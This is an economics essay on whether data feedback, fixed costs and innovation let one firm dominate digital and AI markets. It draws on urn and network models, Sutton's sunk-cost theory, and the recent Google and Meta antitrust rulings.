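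Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, separate two kinds of learning. Google Maps learns across users, so each driver's movements improve the traffic predictions for everyone, including newcomers. A Nest thermostat learns the preferences of one household, which makes that household reluctant to switch but doesn't make the thermostat better for the next buyer. Only learning across users can raise γ on its own. A service that does both has a further advantage, because people who expect to stay with one service want the one that other people will keep improving. Hagiu and Wright suggest that Google's search engine benefits in this way, even though trying Microsoft's Bing is free.

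In their model, a firm that wins one period wins every later one. But the single winner follows partly from the assumption that all customers have the same tastes and buy from whichever firm offers the best deal. The model is more informative about which firm wins, which need not be the one with more data. Suppose the incumbent's product is worth 10 and can't improve with more data, while an entrant's is worth 6 today but would reach 12 with enough customers. If the entrant is patient enough, it can sell below cost at first and take the market.

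### Fixed costs

Digital products cost a lot to create and little to supply to each additional customer, so larger firms have a lower cost per customer. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on development and $50 a year to serve each customer, and charges just enough to cover its costs. Suppose also that a price 1% lower than a rival's raises the odds of winning a customer by 3%. Then γ depends on how many customers the company has.

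| Customers | Cost per customer | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $150 | 2 |
| 40 million | $75 | 1 |
| 100 million | $60 | 0.5 |

At 10 million customers, development makes up two-thirds of the cost, and growth lowers the price quickly. At 100 million it makes up only a sixth, so further growth lowers the price much less. Fixed costs alone can therefore drive out small firms without giving one large firm a decisive advantage over the others. A leader could restore its advantage by spending more on development, which economists call an endogenous sunk cost, but its large rivals may be able to do the same.

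### How Google won web search

In the 1990s the leading search company was Yahoo, which sorted websites into categories by hand. In 2001, according to Prüfer and Schottmüller, Google started using its records of which results people clicked, so that each search could improve later ones. By 2003 Google led the market. Microsoft spent heavily to catch up and, according to Barwise, had lost an estimated $11 billion on search by 2013. He argued that a challenger would need to offer noticeably better results, or some other incentive, for long enough to break people's habit of googling, which would take years and billions of dollars.

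Google overtook search companies that were already established, so early size alone doesn't explain its victory. Prüfer and Schottmüller argue that this is because search became a data-driven market only in 2001. Yahoo had the users before then, but it sorted its directory by hand and did not use data from them to improve it.

The evidence on how much Google's data helped is mixed. Prüfer and Schottmüller cite work by McAfee and colleagues, who found that a search engine with more users improves faster. But Chiou and Tucker found no loss of accuracy when search engines kept users' records for a shorter time. Prüfer and Schottmüller reply that this change made individuals harder to identify but left the total amount of click data the same. Neither finding shows how much better a search engine becomes when its users double, which is the number γ depends on.

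Google's conduct also contributed to its dominance. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) uses the company's illegal monopoly in search as a case study of how control over the flow of new data raises barriers to entry. If illegal conduct helped keep rivals small, Google's market share is larger than feedback alone would have made it.

### The argument applied to AI

A better AI model attracts more users. Their questions, corrections and ratings help the developer train an even better model, which attracts still more users. Hagiu notes that chatbots gained features for collecting this feedback, such as thumbs-up buttons and prompts to choose between two answers. He also expects companies that have customised a model with their own data to find switching costly.

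Korinek and Vipra examined the costs of building frontier AI models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). In *Neural Network Effects*, a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek wrote that training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while running it afterwards was relatively cheap. He considered network effects weaker for AI than for social media, but thought that feedback from data, users' habits and the use of AI to build better AI could still tip the market towards monopoly or oligopoly. This had not happened by October 2024, when 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4 and competition kept prices close to the cost of running them.

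Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model the data loop mathematically. Four developers each have some level of capability and a stock of data from their users. At equal prices, a developer's share of usage is proportional to its capability to the power 2.5. Usage adds to the developer's data, which lose value over time. Data and computing power together raise capability. They conclude that the outcome depends on the ratio between how fast developers extract useful data and how fast the data decay. Above a critical ratio, any small lead grows until one developer has the whole market. Below it, leads fade.

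Under their rule for market shares, if capability is proportional to the number of users raised to the power a, then γ is 2.5 × a. For γ to exceed 1, a must be above 0.4, which means that doubling a developer's users must raise its capability by more than about 32%.

The threshold itself does not survive a check. The condition for a single winner is

(ηQ / μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × g(1 − α) > δ.

Here Q is a developer's usage, η is the rate at which usage becomes useful data, D is the stock of data and μ is its rate of decay. The baseline values are θ = 2.5 for customers' sensitivity to capability, N = 4 developers, g = 1.3 for returns to scale, 1 − α = 0.65 for the weight of data in production, and δ = 0.6 for a penalty on developers that fall behind.

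The derivation assumes a steady state, in which new data exactly replace the data that decay. ηQ therefore equals μD, so the first factor is always 1 and the ratio that was supposed to decide the outcome drops out. If every developer extracts twice as much data from its users, nobody's relative position changes. With the baseline values, the left side of the condition is 1 × 1.875 × 0.845, or about 1.58, well above 0.6. By Zhang and Zhang's own condition, the market they treat as stable should tip. The penalty δ is also on the wrong side. Elsewhere in the paper it makes lagging developers lose value faster and helps drive them out, but in this condition it counts as a force that restores balance.

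The loop could still exist without this threshold, but its strength depends on assumptions about data. In the model, all of a developer's data come from its own users. Real developers have other sources, and the Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that they can get training data from open sources or buy them. Even if the inequality were right, the four developers could coexist if users' data had a weight below about 25% instead of 65%. Hagiu similarly argues that a rival in AI can buy data, write better algorithms or build on open models, whereas getting around an established network is much harder. He makes an exception for a leader with unique data, which he considers rare.

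Each customer in Zhang and Zhang's model also chooses only one developer. In a survey of active chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that over four in five used at least two services and more than half used three or more. Someone who uses three chatbots can give feedback to three developers. Active users probably use more services than most people, but they may also supply much of the useful feedback.

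### When the feedback levels off

The main objection to all three mechanisms is that their benefits often flatten as a firm grows. Hagiu and Wright describe S-shaped learning curves, where the first data help little, the next bring rapid improvement, and beyond some point more data add almost nothing. γ may then be above 1 only in the middle of the curve.

Arthur recognised that both technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption run out. Suppose that in the earlier example each technology stops improving after its first 100 adopters. Once both have passed 100, R-adopters get 22 from A and 20 from B, while S-adopters get 20 from A and 23 from B, so R-adopters always choose A and S-adopters always choose B. Lock-in can happen only before that point, and it does so about one time in seven. Otherwise the market settles near 50/50.

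An urn with a ceiling on attractiveness behaves in much the same way. Monopoly becomes impossible because the sum that determines whether one can form is infinite. If two firms' attractiveness levels off at 12 and 10, their shares tend to 55% and 45%, no matter how large the early lead. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that their result requires quality to have no upper limit. With a limit, the weaker firm would catch up as the leader approached that limit, as long as some customers always preferred the weaker firm.

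Much therefore depends on where the curve flattens relative to the size of the market. If 10 million users teach a developer nearly everything that users can teach, a market of a billion people has room for many developers. If it takes 600 million users and each person uses only one service, at most one developer can reach that number.

Defenders of the single-winner view can reply that the limit on what a model can learn from its users rises with each new kind of task. A model that has learned all it can from short conversations may still have much to learn from week-long software projects, and the developer with the most users will collect that experience fastest. But records of short conversations may be of little use for learning to do long projects, so a rival could start not far behind. The leader would have to win again with each new kind of task, and the users it had at the time would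 help it more than the data it had already collected.

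## The case that innovation keeps any winner from lasting

A leader that has to win again with each new kind of task may eventually lose. People who expect this make two separate claims. One is that a leader's own products improve more slowly as it grows, because good ideas get harder to find, so its size helps it less and less. The other is that outsiders' innovations restart the contest, however far ahead the leader was. There is good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but this may help large firms as much as small ones. Outsiders sometimes end a leader's dominance, but when γ is above 1 they rarely do it with a better product alone.

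### When ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing an earlier version of the work, reports that research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this and later evidence, finds that the effort needed for each improvement has kept rising across varied fields.

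γ falls if extra research improves a large firm's product less and less. Suppose a firm with twice as many customers as its rival does twice as much research, and a product that is 1% better attracts customers 4% faster. If the extra research makes the larger firm's product 20% better, it gains customers 2.07 times as fast as its rival, and γ is about 1.05. If the extra research makes the product only 5% better, the firm gains customers 1.22 times as fast, and γ is about 0.28.

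Bloom and colleagues' chip figures compare one industry at different dates, not large and small firms at the same date, so they don't show that this has happened to leading firms. Suppose a leader with 200 researchers improves its product by 10% a year, and a rival with 100 improves its product by 5%. If research productivity halves for both, they improve by 5% and 2.5%, so the leader still pulls away, but more slowly.

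The growing difficulty of finding new ideas helps a smaller firm only if the leader faces it first, for instance because rivals can copy what the leader has already discovered. Otherwise it may help the leader. Conversable Economist (2020) points out that the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has risen and fallen only slightly, so extra effort has largely made up for ideas being harder to find. An industry that needs 18 times as many researchers to make the same progress favors firms that can pay for them.

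### How much better an entrant has to be

Outsiders with good enough products don't need the leader to slow down. The urn model can show how good those products must be if each firm's attractiveness is quality × size^γ, where quality is anything that multiplies the firm's attractiveness regardless of its size. An entrant with 1% of the leader's customers then needs 100^γ times the leader's quality to be as likely as the leader to win the next customer.

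The same entrant, at one-hundredth of the leader's size, can win in the long run with a smaller quality advantage. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that when γ is above 1 and the market is already large, the likely monopolist is the firm with the highest value of quality × size^(γ−1). To be that firm, the entrant needs 100^(γ−1) times the leader's quality.

| γ | Quality needed for an even chance of the next customer | Quality needed to become the likely long-run winner |
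|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | No single winner; quality decides the shares |
| 1 | 100 times | Any advantage |
| 1.2 | 251 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The two requirements differ because an entrant can win a minority of new customers and still grow faster than the leader in percentage terms. Suppose γ is 1.5, the leader has 100 times as many customers as the entrant, and the entrant has 20 times the leader's quality. The entrant wins only about 2% of new customers, but it needs only about 1% to match the leader's percentage growth. Its growth speeds up as it catches up. By the time it has a tenth of the leader's customers, its percentage growth is more than six times the leader's.

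At γ = 0.5, an entrant whose product is as good as the leader's grows ten times as fast at first in percentage terms, and the two eventually reach equal market shares. If the entrant's product has twice the pull, it ends up with 80% of the market, however large the leader's head start.

However, "in the long run" may mean after the market has grown enormously. On the typical path, the entrant with 20 times the leader's quality catches up once the market has grown about sevenfold. An entrant with 11 times the quality, just above the threshold, needs the market to grow nearly 200-fold. At γ = 1, an entrant whose product has twice the pull of the leader's also needs nearly 200-fold growth. A mature market is unlikely to grow that much, so its leader could be safe even from products that would overtake it if growth continued.

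The required quality isn't quite as extreme as the table suggests, because a small improvement in quality can increase pull a lot. If a 1% better product has 4% more pull, a product must be about 1.8 times as good to have 10 times the pull, and about 5.6 times as good to have 1,000 times the pull. But customers who are that sensitive to quality also react strongly to any improvement the leader gets from its size, which raises γ.

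### A steady supply of better newcomers

Even if most entrants fail, a market with thousands of them may eventually produce one that is good enough. Borgs and colleagues found three possible patterns, or phases, in their network with fitness, where a page's pull is fitness × links:

- If all pages have the same fitness, the earliest ones become the largest. This is the first-mover-advantage phase.
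- If fitness varies and very fit pages are fairly common, fitter pages grow faster, but each page's share of all links still shrinks as the network grows. Borgs and colleagues call this phase "fit-get-richer".
- If fitness has an upper limit and pages close to it are rare enough, a constant fraction of links keeps moving to ever fitter newcomers. This is the "innovation-pays-off" phase.

Fitter newcomers can take a large share of links from existing pages only if excellent newcomers are rare. If fitness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, one newcomer in ten scores above 0.9. The many good pages compete with one another, and even the best gain links only as about t^0.8, where t is the number of pages. Since the total number of links grows as t, each page's share falls. If high scores are much rarer, with only one newcomer in a thousand above 0.9 (a density of 3(1 − f)² for fitness f), the few best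 pages have little competition and grow almost as fast as the whole network. For any date, at least half of all links in the long run will then go to pages fitter than any that existed on that date.

The market can still be unevenly divided. *Time-invariant degree growth in preferential attachment network models* (Sun, Medo and Staab, 2019) describes this phase as a winner-takes-all effect because the fittest page takes a fixed fraction of the network. Such a market could always have a very large firm, even if no firm held that position permanently.

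All three phases assume γ = 1, where a fitter page grows faster in percentage terms whatever its size. When γ is above 1, a newcomer also has to overcome the leader's size advantage. If γ is 1.5 and the leader has a million links, a newcomer with one link needs 1,000 times the leader's fitness just to match its percentage growth. Once the leader has 100 million links, the newcomer needs 10,000 times its fitness. If fitness has an upper limit, as it does in the innovation-pays-off phase, the leader will eventually become too large for any newcomer to catch.

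### Products that age

A leader may also lose its appeal because its product gets old. Sun and colleagues looked for this effect in the citations of 564,517 physics papers. In models without ageing, the oldest papers keep a large advantage, but in the data, as papers aged, those published up to 30 years apart gained citations in almost the same pattern, so being early brought no special advantage.

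They then added ageing to the model with fitness, so that a page's pull is its number of links multiplied by its fitness and by a factor that falls towards zero with age. They proved that this prevents a single winner. Each page's percentage growth rate falls towards zero as it ages, while the network keeps growing at a steady percentage rate, so every page, however fit, eventually grows more slowly than the network, and its share then declines. In one of their simulations, a few pages became very large when ageing was left out, but no page kept a fixed fraction of the links once pull declined roughly in inverse proportion to age.

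This proof also depends on γ = 1. In *The dynamics of power laws*, Garavaglia, van der Hofstad and Woeginger (2017) proved that when attachment is super-linear (γ above 1), growth still explodes, as it does in the urn model, whatever form the ageing takes. Ageing in their model gradually slows the rate at which a page gains links, but a lucky page can gain infinitely many links in an arbitrarily short time, before ageing has had much effect.

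*Phase Transitions in an Aging Network* (Basu Hajra and Sen, 2004) found that steep enough ageing can prevent a single winner even when γ, the exponent on a page's links, is well above 1. The paper simulated networks of up to 4,000 pages in which a page's pull is links^γ multiplied by a power of its age. At γ = 3, a single hub formed unless pull fell faster than age to the power −2.5. At that threshold, a page whose number of links stays the same loses about 82% of its pull each time its age doubles.

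The two results differ because the papers measure age differently. Garavaglia and colleagues measure it in time, so a page that grows explosively is still young when it wins. Basu Hajra and Sen measure it by how many newcomers have arrived since, so the leader ages as the network grows. A product that wins its market within a year, with hardly any time to go out of date, is like the first case, while one that looks older with every rival launch is closer to the second.

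### When customers choose again

Ageing may also cause existing customers to leave, but those who choose again may still choose the leader. *Nonlinear preferential rewiring in fixed-size networks as a diffusion process* (Johnson, Torres and Marro, 2009) models a network with a fixed number of members and links, in which one link at a time breaks and attaches to another member. The outcome depends on how strongly size affects losses compared with gains. If links break at random, a member twice as large loses twice as many links, and a few hubs form whenever γ is above 1.

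More switching won't stop the feedback unless leading firms lose customers more than in proportion to their size, or customers stop caring about size when they choose again. For example, at γ = 1.5, a firm twice as large as its rival wins 2.8 times as many of the customers who are switching. If it loses twice as many customers as its rival, its lead grows. Its lead shrinks only if it loses more than 2.8 times as many, perhaps because large firms give worse service.

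A new market can have that second effect, because a company's customers in the old market may give it little advantage in the new one. Suppose again that γ is 1.5 and the leader has 100 times as many customers as the entrant. If only 2% of the leader's customers follow it into the new market and all of the entrant's do, the leader has twice as many customers there. The entrant then needs 2.8 times the leader's quality for an even chance of winning the next customer, compared with 1,000 times in the old market. It needs only 1.4 times the leader's quality to become the likely long-run winner.

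### Why outsiders may innovate more

Unlike a scientific paper, a firm can replace its old products with new ones, so whether ageing threatens a market leader depends on whether it does this. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a reason a monopolist might be slow to do so, which is now called the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and a new product would earn $150 million a year for whoever sells it. An outsider who takes over the market gains $150 million, but the monopolist gains only $50 million because it loses the profits from its old product. If developing the new product costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the outsider would profit from developing it.

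The argument assumes that the monopolist will keep its $100 million if it does nothing. If an outsider is about to launch the product, the monopolist will lose its old profits either way, so it has as much to gain from innovating first as the outsider does. The replacement effect is therefore strongest when a leader doesn't foresee the threat.

New firms may also be more attractive to inventors, a possibility Ma and Yang (2024) study in *Technology Driven Market Concentration through Idea Allocation*. In their model, an inventor with an idea can found a start-up or join a large, established company. The company can help turn the idea into a product, but it has to adapt its existing business to the new technology, and its shares only weakly reward one inventor's effort. The more novel the technology, the harder it is for the company to adapt, and the more inventors choose start-ups.

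To test this, Ma and Yang measured the novelty of each year's US patents. Their index compares how often later patents cite the new ones with how often the new ones cite earlier patents, over five years in each direction. Novelty peaked in the mid-1980s, the mid-1990s and, less strongly, the early 2010s. Around those peaks, new businesses produced a larger share of patents, and market concentration, measured by the HHI of firms' sales, was lower. When they varied only the novelty of technology in their model, it reproduced 47.4% of the long-run rise in concentration. The model's fluctuations around that trend had a correlation of 0.932 with the actual ones.

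That is a close match, but it covers only three waves, and other things may have changed at the same times. Concentration can also fall without the leaders losing their positions, because many small new firms can bring down the average. Ma and Yang also report findings that count against the idea that harder discoveries hurt leaders. They connect the long gap between the second and third peaks with Bloom and colleagues' evidence, and argue that the lack of breakthroughs sent inventors to established firms and raised concentration.

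Rivals can also catch up without inventing anything, through knowledge spillovers, in which firms make use of another firm's discoveries. Suppose that each year a leader improves its product by 10 points and its rivals then close half of the gap. The gap left at the end of each year settles at 10 points, or at 40 if rivals close only a fifth of it. Ma and Yang cite work by Akcigit and Ates, who attribute rising concentration in the US to a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to those behind them.

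Spillovers limit how far a leader's products can pull ahead, but not how many customers it can have. They weaken the feedback between size and growth most where size helps mainly by improving the product, as when a firm learns from its users' data. Where customers want to be on the same network as their friends, a rival can copy every feature and still have little to offer people whose friends use the leader's network.

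### How two courts weighed new rivals

Two recent American cases depended partly on whether new technology was already undoing a leader's dominance. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. In September 2025, he rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

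Mehta considered AI companies better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft, and this was one reason he didn't break Google up. But he didn't assume that chatbots would win without help, and he applied the ban on exclusive deals to Google's own chatbot, Gemini, so that the company couldn't use the same methods in the new market. Sharing search data affects the feedback more directly, because it gives rivals some of what Google learns from its much larger number of users.

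Both sides appealed. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, they jointly asked the federal appeals court in Washington to prioritize the case so that it could hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026.

In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused Meta of monopolising "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. The FTC had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, whether or not it had one in the past. Boasberg found that the FTC had not proved this, because Facebook and Instagram now competed with the video services TikTok and YouTube. When people couldn't use Meta's apps, they turned to those two first.

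TikTok could attract people without their Facebook friends because it offered videos chosen by an algorithm, mostly from strangers. Meta's apps then became more like it. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes Meta's argument on appeal that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. If so, the number of friends already on a service matters much less to a newcomer than it once did, and one of the main sources of a high γ has weakened. However, video services may have their own feedback, because they use data on what people watch to improve recommendations.

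The ruling may not be final, because the FTC asked an appeals court in October 2026 to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce is among those urging the court not to reinstate it (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*).

In both cases the threat came from a different kind of product, not a slightly better version of the leader's. Chatbots answer questions differently from search engines, and TikTok made social media less dependent on friends. This fits the model, in which an entrant has a much better chance when existing customers no longer give the leader an advantage. The two rulings are weaker evidence that winners don't last. Google had led web search for about two decades when Mehta ruled, and part of his reasoning was a forecast. Boasberg decided that Meta had no monopoly in a market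 that included TikTok and YouTube, but he did not decide that its apps had lost their users.

### Buying the entrant

The FTC's case against Meta was about its purchases of two companies that might have become rivals. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion and agreed in 2014 to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion. If leading companies can buy successful entrants, they may keep their lead even when the new products come from others.

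Leaders can often outbid everyone else. Suppose the monopolist from the earlier example, which earns $100 million a year, faces a start-up that already has a better product. If the two compete, prices fall and each earns $40 million. If the monopolist buys the start-up, it earns $150 million. The purchase is therefore worth up to $110 million a year to the monopolist, while the start-up would earn only $40 million on its own. Its owners have good reason to sell, even if they are certain their product is better.

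Ma and Yang cite studies by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma and by Akcigit and Goldschlag suggesting that established firms acquire innovative start-ups or hire inventors and then abandon their ideas to prevent competition. Concentration could therefore cause low novelty as well as result from it, and Ma and Yang accept that each may reinforce the other.

Buying every threat is difficult when technology changes quickly, because a leader has to recognise the important start-ups early and their owners have to be willing to sell. Ma and Yang cite research by Bowen, Frésard and Hoberg, who found that more start-ups stay independent in periods of rapid technological change. Competition authorities can also block a purchase, although American regulators allowed Facebook to buy Instagram and WhatsApp.

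### Eclipsed but not displaced

A leader that can't buy its challengers may still keep its original market, as Barwise's phrase implies. In his LSE Business Review article, he doubted that "creative destruction", the replacement of old businesses by new ones, would eventually end the technology giants' dominance. He made a partial exception for Apple, which faced growing competition from Samsung and other makers of expensive Android phones.

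If Barwise is right, innovation leaves a winner with the market it has won but limits its control beyond that market. After the PC arrived, IBM's mainframe customers still had to deal with IBM, but IBM no longer led the computer industry. Its dominance therefore lasted if the concern is whether mainframe customers have a choice of supplier, but not if the concern is who controls computing.

The company that leads the old market may also do well in the new one. It has money, engineers and a way to reach millions of existing customers, though those customers don't automatically give it an advantage there. Chatbots may overtake web search, but Google makes both the leading search engine and one of the strongest AI models.

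## The case that a few large firms survive

Google could move from search into chatbots because it could pay for the research, which few companies can do. People who expect a few large firms to survive argue that this cost keeps most entrants out, but that no survivor gains enough from its size to drive out the rest. The best-known version of the argument comes from John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991), he examined twenty food and drink markets in six countries to explain how their concentration had changed.

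### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

A firm that enters a market has to spend money it can't recover, which economists call a sunk cost. Technology or law sets some of these costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory or of a licence. When these are the only sunk costs, a larger market has room for more firms. But firms choose how much to spend on research and advertising, which Sutton's theory calls endogenous sunk costs. As the market grows, there is more to win, so existing firms spend more and a newcomer has to match them.

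*Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) illustrates this with a simple model by the economist Richard Schmalensee. The model is about advertising, but research can take its place. Suppose that prices are fixed and that customers together pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. Each firm also has an entry cost equivalent to $1 billion a year. If that is the only other cost, 100 equal firms can break even.

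Now suppose research attracts customers. Each firm's pull is its research spending raised to a power r, and its market share is its pull divided by the total pull of all firms. The power r measures how customers respond to research, unlike γ, which measures how they respond to size. At r = 1.3, doubling research spending multiplies a firm's pull by about 2.5.

With three firms, each spends about $28.9 billion a year on research. At that level, spending another 1% would cost a firm $0.29 billion and raise its share from 33.3% to 33.6%, which is worth the same $0.29 billion. Each firm takes in $33.3 billion and keeps about $3.4 billion after research and the entry cost. If a fourth firm entered, each would take in $25 billion and spend $24.4 billion on research, leaving too little to cover the $1 billion entry cost.

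If n equal firms compete for a total margin V, each spends V × r × (n − 1)/n² on research. The table shows how many firms can cover their costs.

| Total margin per year | No spending on research | r = 0.9 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 firms | 3 firms | 2 firms |
| $100 billion | 100 firms | 15 firms | 3 firms |
| $1 trillion | 1,000 firms | 108 firms | 4 firms |

When r is above 1, the number of firms cannot exceed r/(r − 1), which is 4.3 at r = 1.3. A market a thousand times larger would still hold at most four firms. Four equal firms have an HHI of 2,500, which counts as highly concentrated. Even if entry were free, a fifth firm couldn't make a profit, because research alone would use up everything it could earn. When r is 1 or below, extra research wins too few customers to set off an escalation in research spending, and the number of firms keeps growing with the market.

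The fixed price makes the example simple but unrealistic. In *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001), prices fall as the number of firms rises. In the basic model, which has no research, the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of market revenue to entry cost. A market with $100 billion of revenue and a $1 billion entry cost has 10 firms, and a market a hundred times larger with the same entry cost has 100. When the model includes spending on quality, market growth beyond a certain point stops reducing concentration and can even increase it.

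Price competition can also limit the number of firms directly. Shaked and Sutton's *Natural Oligopolies* (1983) shows when a market with products of different quality has a maximum number of firms. Polo explains that this can happen when better quality mainly requires more spending up front and adds little to the cost of each sale. The best products can then become so cheap that nobody wants the worse ones. Shaked and Sutton's *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (1987) uses the same approach to connect advertising and research with industries that stay concentrated however large the economy becomes.

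### A minimum, not a forecast

Sutton's theory gives a lower bound on concentration, and a market can be far above it. A market with room for four firms may have only two, or it may have one firm with 90% of the market and three small ones. The theory doesn't predict which firms will survive, or that only one will. The three firms in the example have equal shares only because they are identical. Anderson (2020), in *A Note on Endogenous Market Structure under Heterogeneous Firms*, recalculated the lower bound for firms with different research costs and found that it depends on how much their products differ in quality.

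The theory also doesn't predict how long a leader will last. According to *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004), that depends on how the leader responds when a rival narrows the gap. The leader may try harder than the rival and widen the gap again, or it may relax and be overtaken. Game theory gives little guidance on which will happen, because the outcome depends on details such as what each firm believes the other will do.

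Sutton therefore proposed a neutral benchmark in which the gap is equally likely to widen or narrow. Even then, one firm can stay ahead for a surprisingly long time by luck. He found that apparently similar Japanese manufacturing industries could behave very differently, and that the pattern within one industry could change between periods.

Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*, a review of Sutton's later book on research-intensive industries, praised its combination of theory and case studies but thought the evidence was messier than the theory. The theory is hard to apply to a new industry, partly because nobody can observe r directly. High research spending alone doesn't show that r is above 1. At r = 0.9, the 15 firms in the $100 billion market together spend $84 billion on research, almost as much as the three firms at r = 1.3.

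### What it costs to compete in AI

AI has the high up-front costs that the theory requires. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computation used to train Google's Gemini Ultra model in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that spending on computation for leading models had about tripled every year for 15 years. At that rate, the $130 million would grow to $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra thought that, by simple extrapolation, models could even cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade.

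They concluded that the number of developers a market of a given size could support was shrinking fast. But the market was also growing, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. In Sutton's theory the two are connected, because developers spend more when they expect a larger market. Costs and revenue can therefore both rise without leaving a single survivor or bringing in more competitors.

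Some developers had already given up competing on their own. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra thought rising investment requirements were an important factor in these deals.

Spending has since grown much larger. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Developers without their own data centres have also committed to very large payments for computing. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed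 and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Not all of this money is a sunk cost in Sutton's sense. Polo describes the opposite extreme, a market in which an entrant can resell its equipment for whatever value remains and leave without loss. Data centres lie in between. Their owners can rent them to other customers, though perhaps at a lower price if demand for AI disappoints. A model loses much of its value once rivals surpass it. A company that has promised to buy computing for years also can't easily drop that commitment.

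The cost of training a single model is a poor measure of the cost of competing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high and that better algorithms have contributed most to recent progress. This weakens forecasts that only extrapolate the growth of training runs.

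Competing is still expensive. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Sutton's argument applies equally well if developers spend the money on thousands of experiments. Rivals could catch up more easily, though, because they may learn about a better algorithm without paying for the experiments that led to it.

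### Scarce inputs and one model for many uses

Money alone may not be enough to enter the market. Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, so most developers depended on the same supplier. Researchers with the right experience were also scarce. They prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and talented colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders.

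Data were becoming harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Companies such as Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while others can generate artificial training data, which requires more computing power. Each of these shortages favours companies that are already large or rich, but there are several such companies.

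AI developers also benefit from economies of scope. The same model can edit an essay, find an error in computer code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over all these uses. A rival that trained its own model only to edit text would have to recover the whole cost from editing. It could save money by adapting another developer's model, but would then depend on that developer.

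### Ties to cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic obtained money and computing power from companies that rent out data centres. By the time Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, which used Google as its preferred cloud provider. Google handled every stage itself, from chips and data centres to models and products such as Gmail.

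These ties can keep more developers in the market, because a cloud company may finance a developer long before the developer's revenue covers its costs. But a cloud company can also be a competitor. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was developing its own models, could strangle OpenAI through its control over the company's computing. They also worried about distribution, because Google and Microsoft had built AI into office software that people already used, which gave their models an advantage that had little to do with quality.

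Several developers may survive without being fully independent. If two AI companies rely on the same investor, chips and data centres, customers can still choose between their models, but one supplier may be able to limit both companies.

### How small products survive

Sutton's theory explains why large firms remain large, but many markets also have a long tail of small products. In *Winner-take-all or long tail?*, Lamberson (2016) argues that small products can survive even when popularity attracts buyers, because people rarely compare everything on offer. They first discard most options by a simple rule, then choose among the rest. Someone buying a camera might exclude every model above a certain price or without image stabilisation, then pick the best-selling one that remains.

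Lamberson simulated 10,000 buyers choosing one after another among 100 products. Each product is a random point on a square, and so is each buyer's ideal. Buyers consider only products within some distance of their ideal, and this distance varies from buyer to buyer. Among those products, one is more attractive the more it has already sold and the closer it is to the buyer's ideal.

| Version of the model | Leader's average share | Products with at least 0.1% of sales |
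|---|---|---|
| Popularity doesn't matter | 3% | almost all 100 |
| Popularity matters, and buyers first discard options | 38% | about 49 |
| Popularity matters, and buyers consider everything | 96% | about 11 |

If buyers consider everything, a product with a lead of more than about 1,400 sales wins every later buyer, whatever their tastes. If they rule out some options first, even a lead of a million sales won't win over a buyer who has ruled out the leader, so small products can keep their customers indefinitely. The popularity effect is equally strong in the last two versions, so a weaker effect doesn't explain why small products survive.

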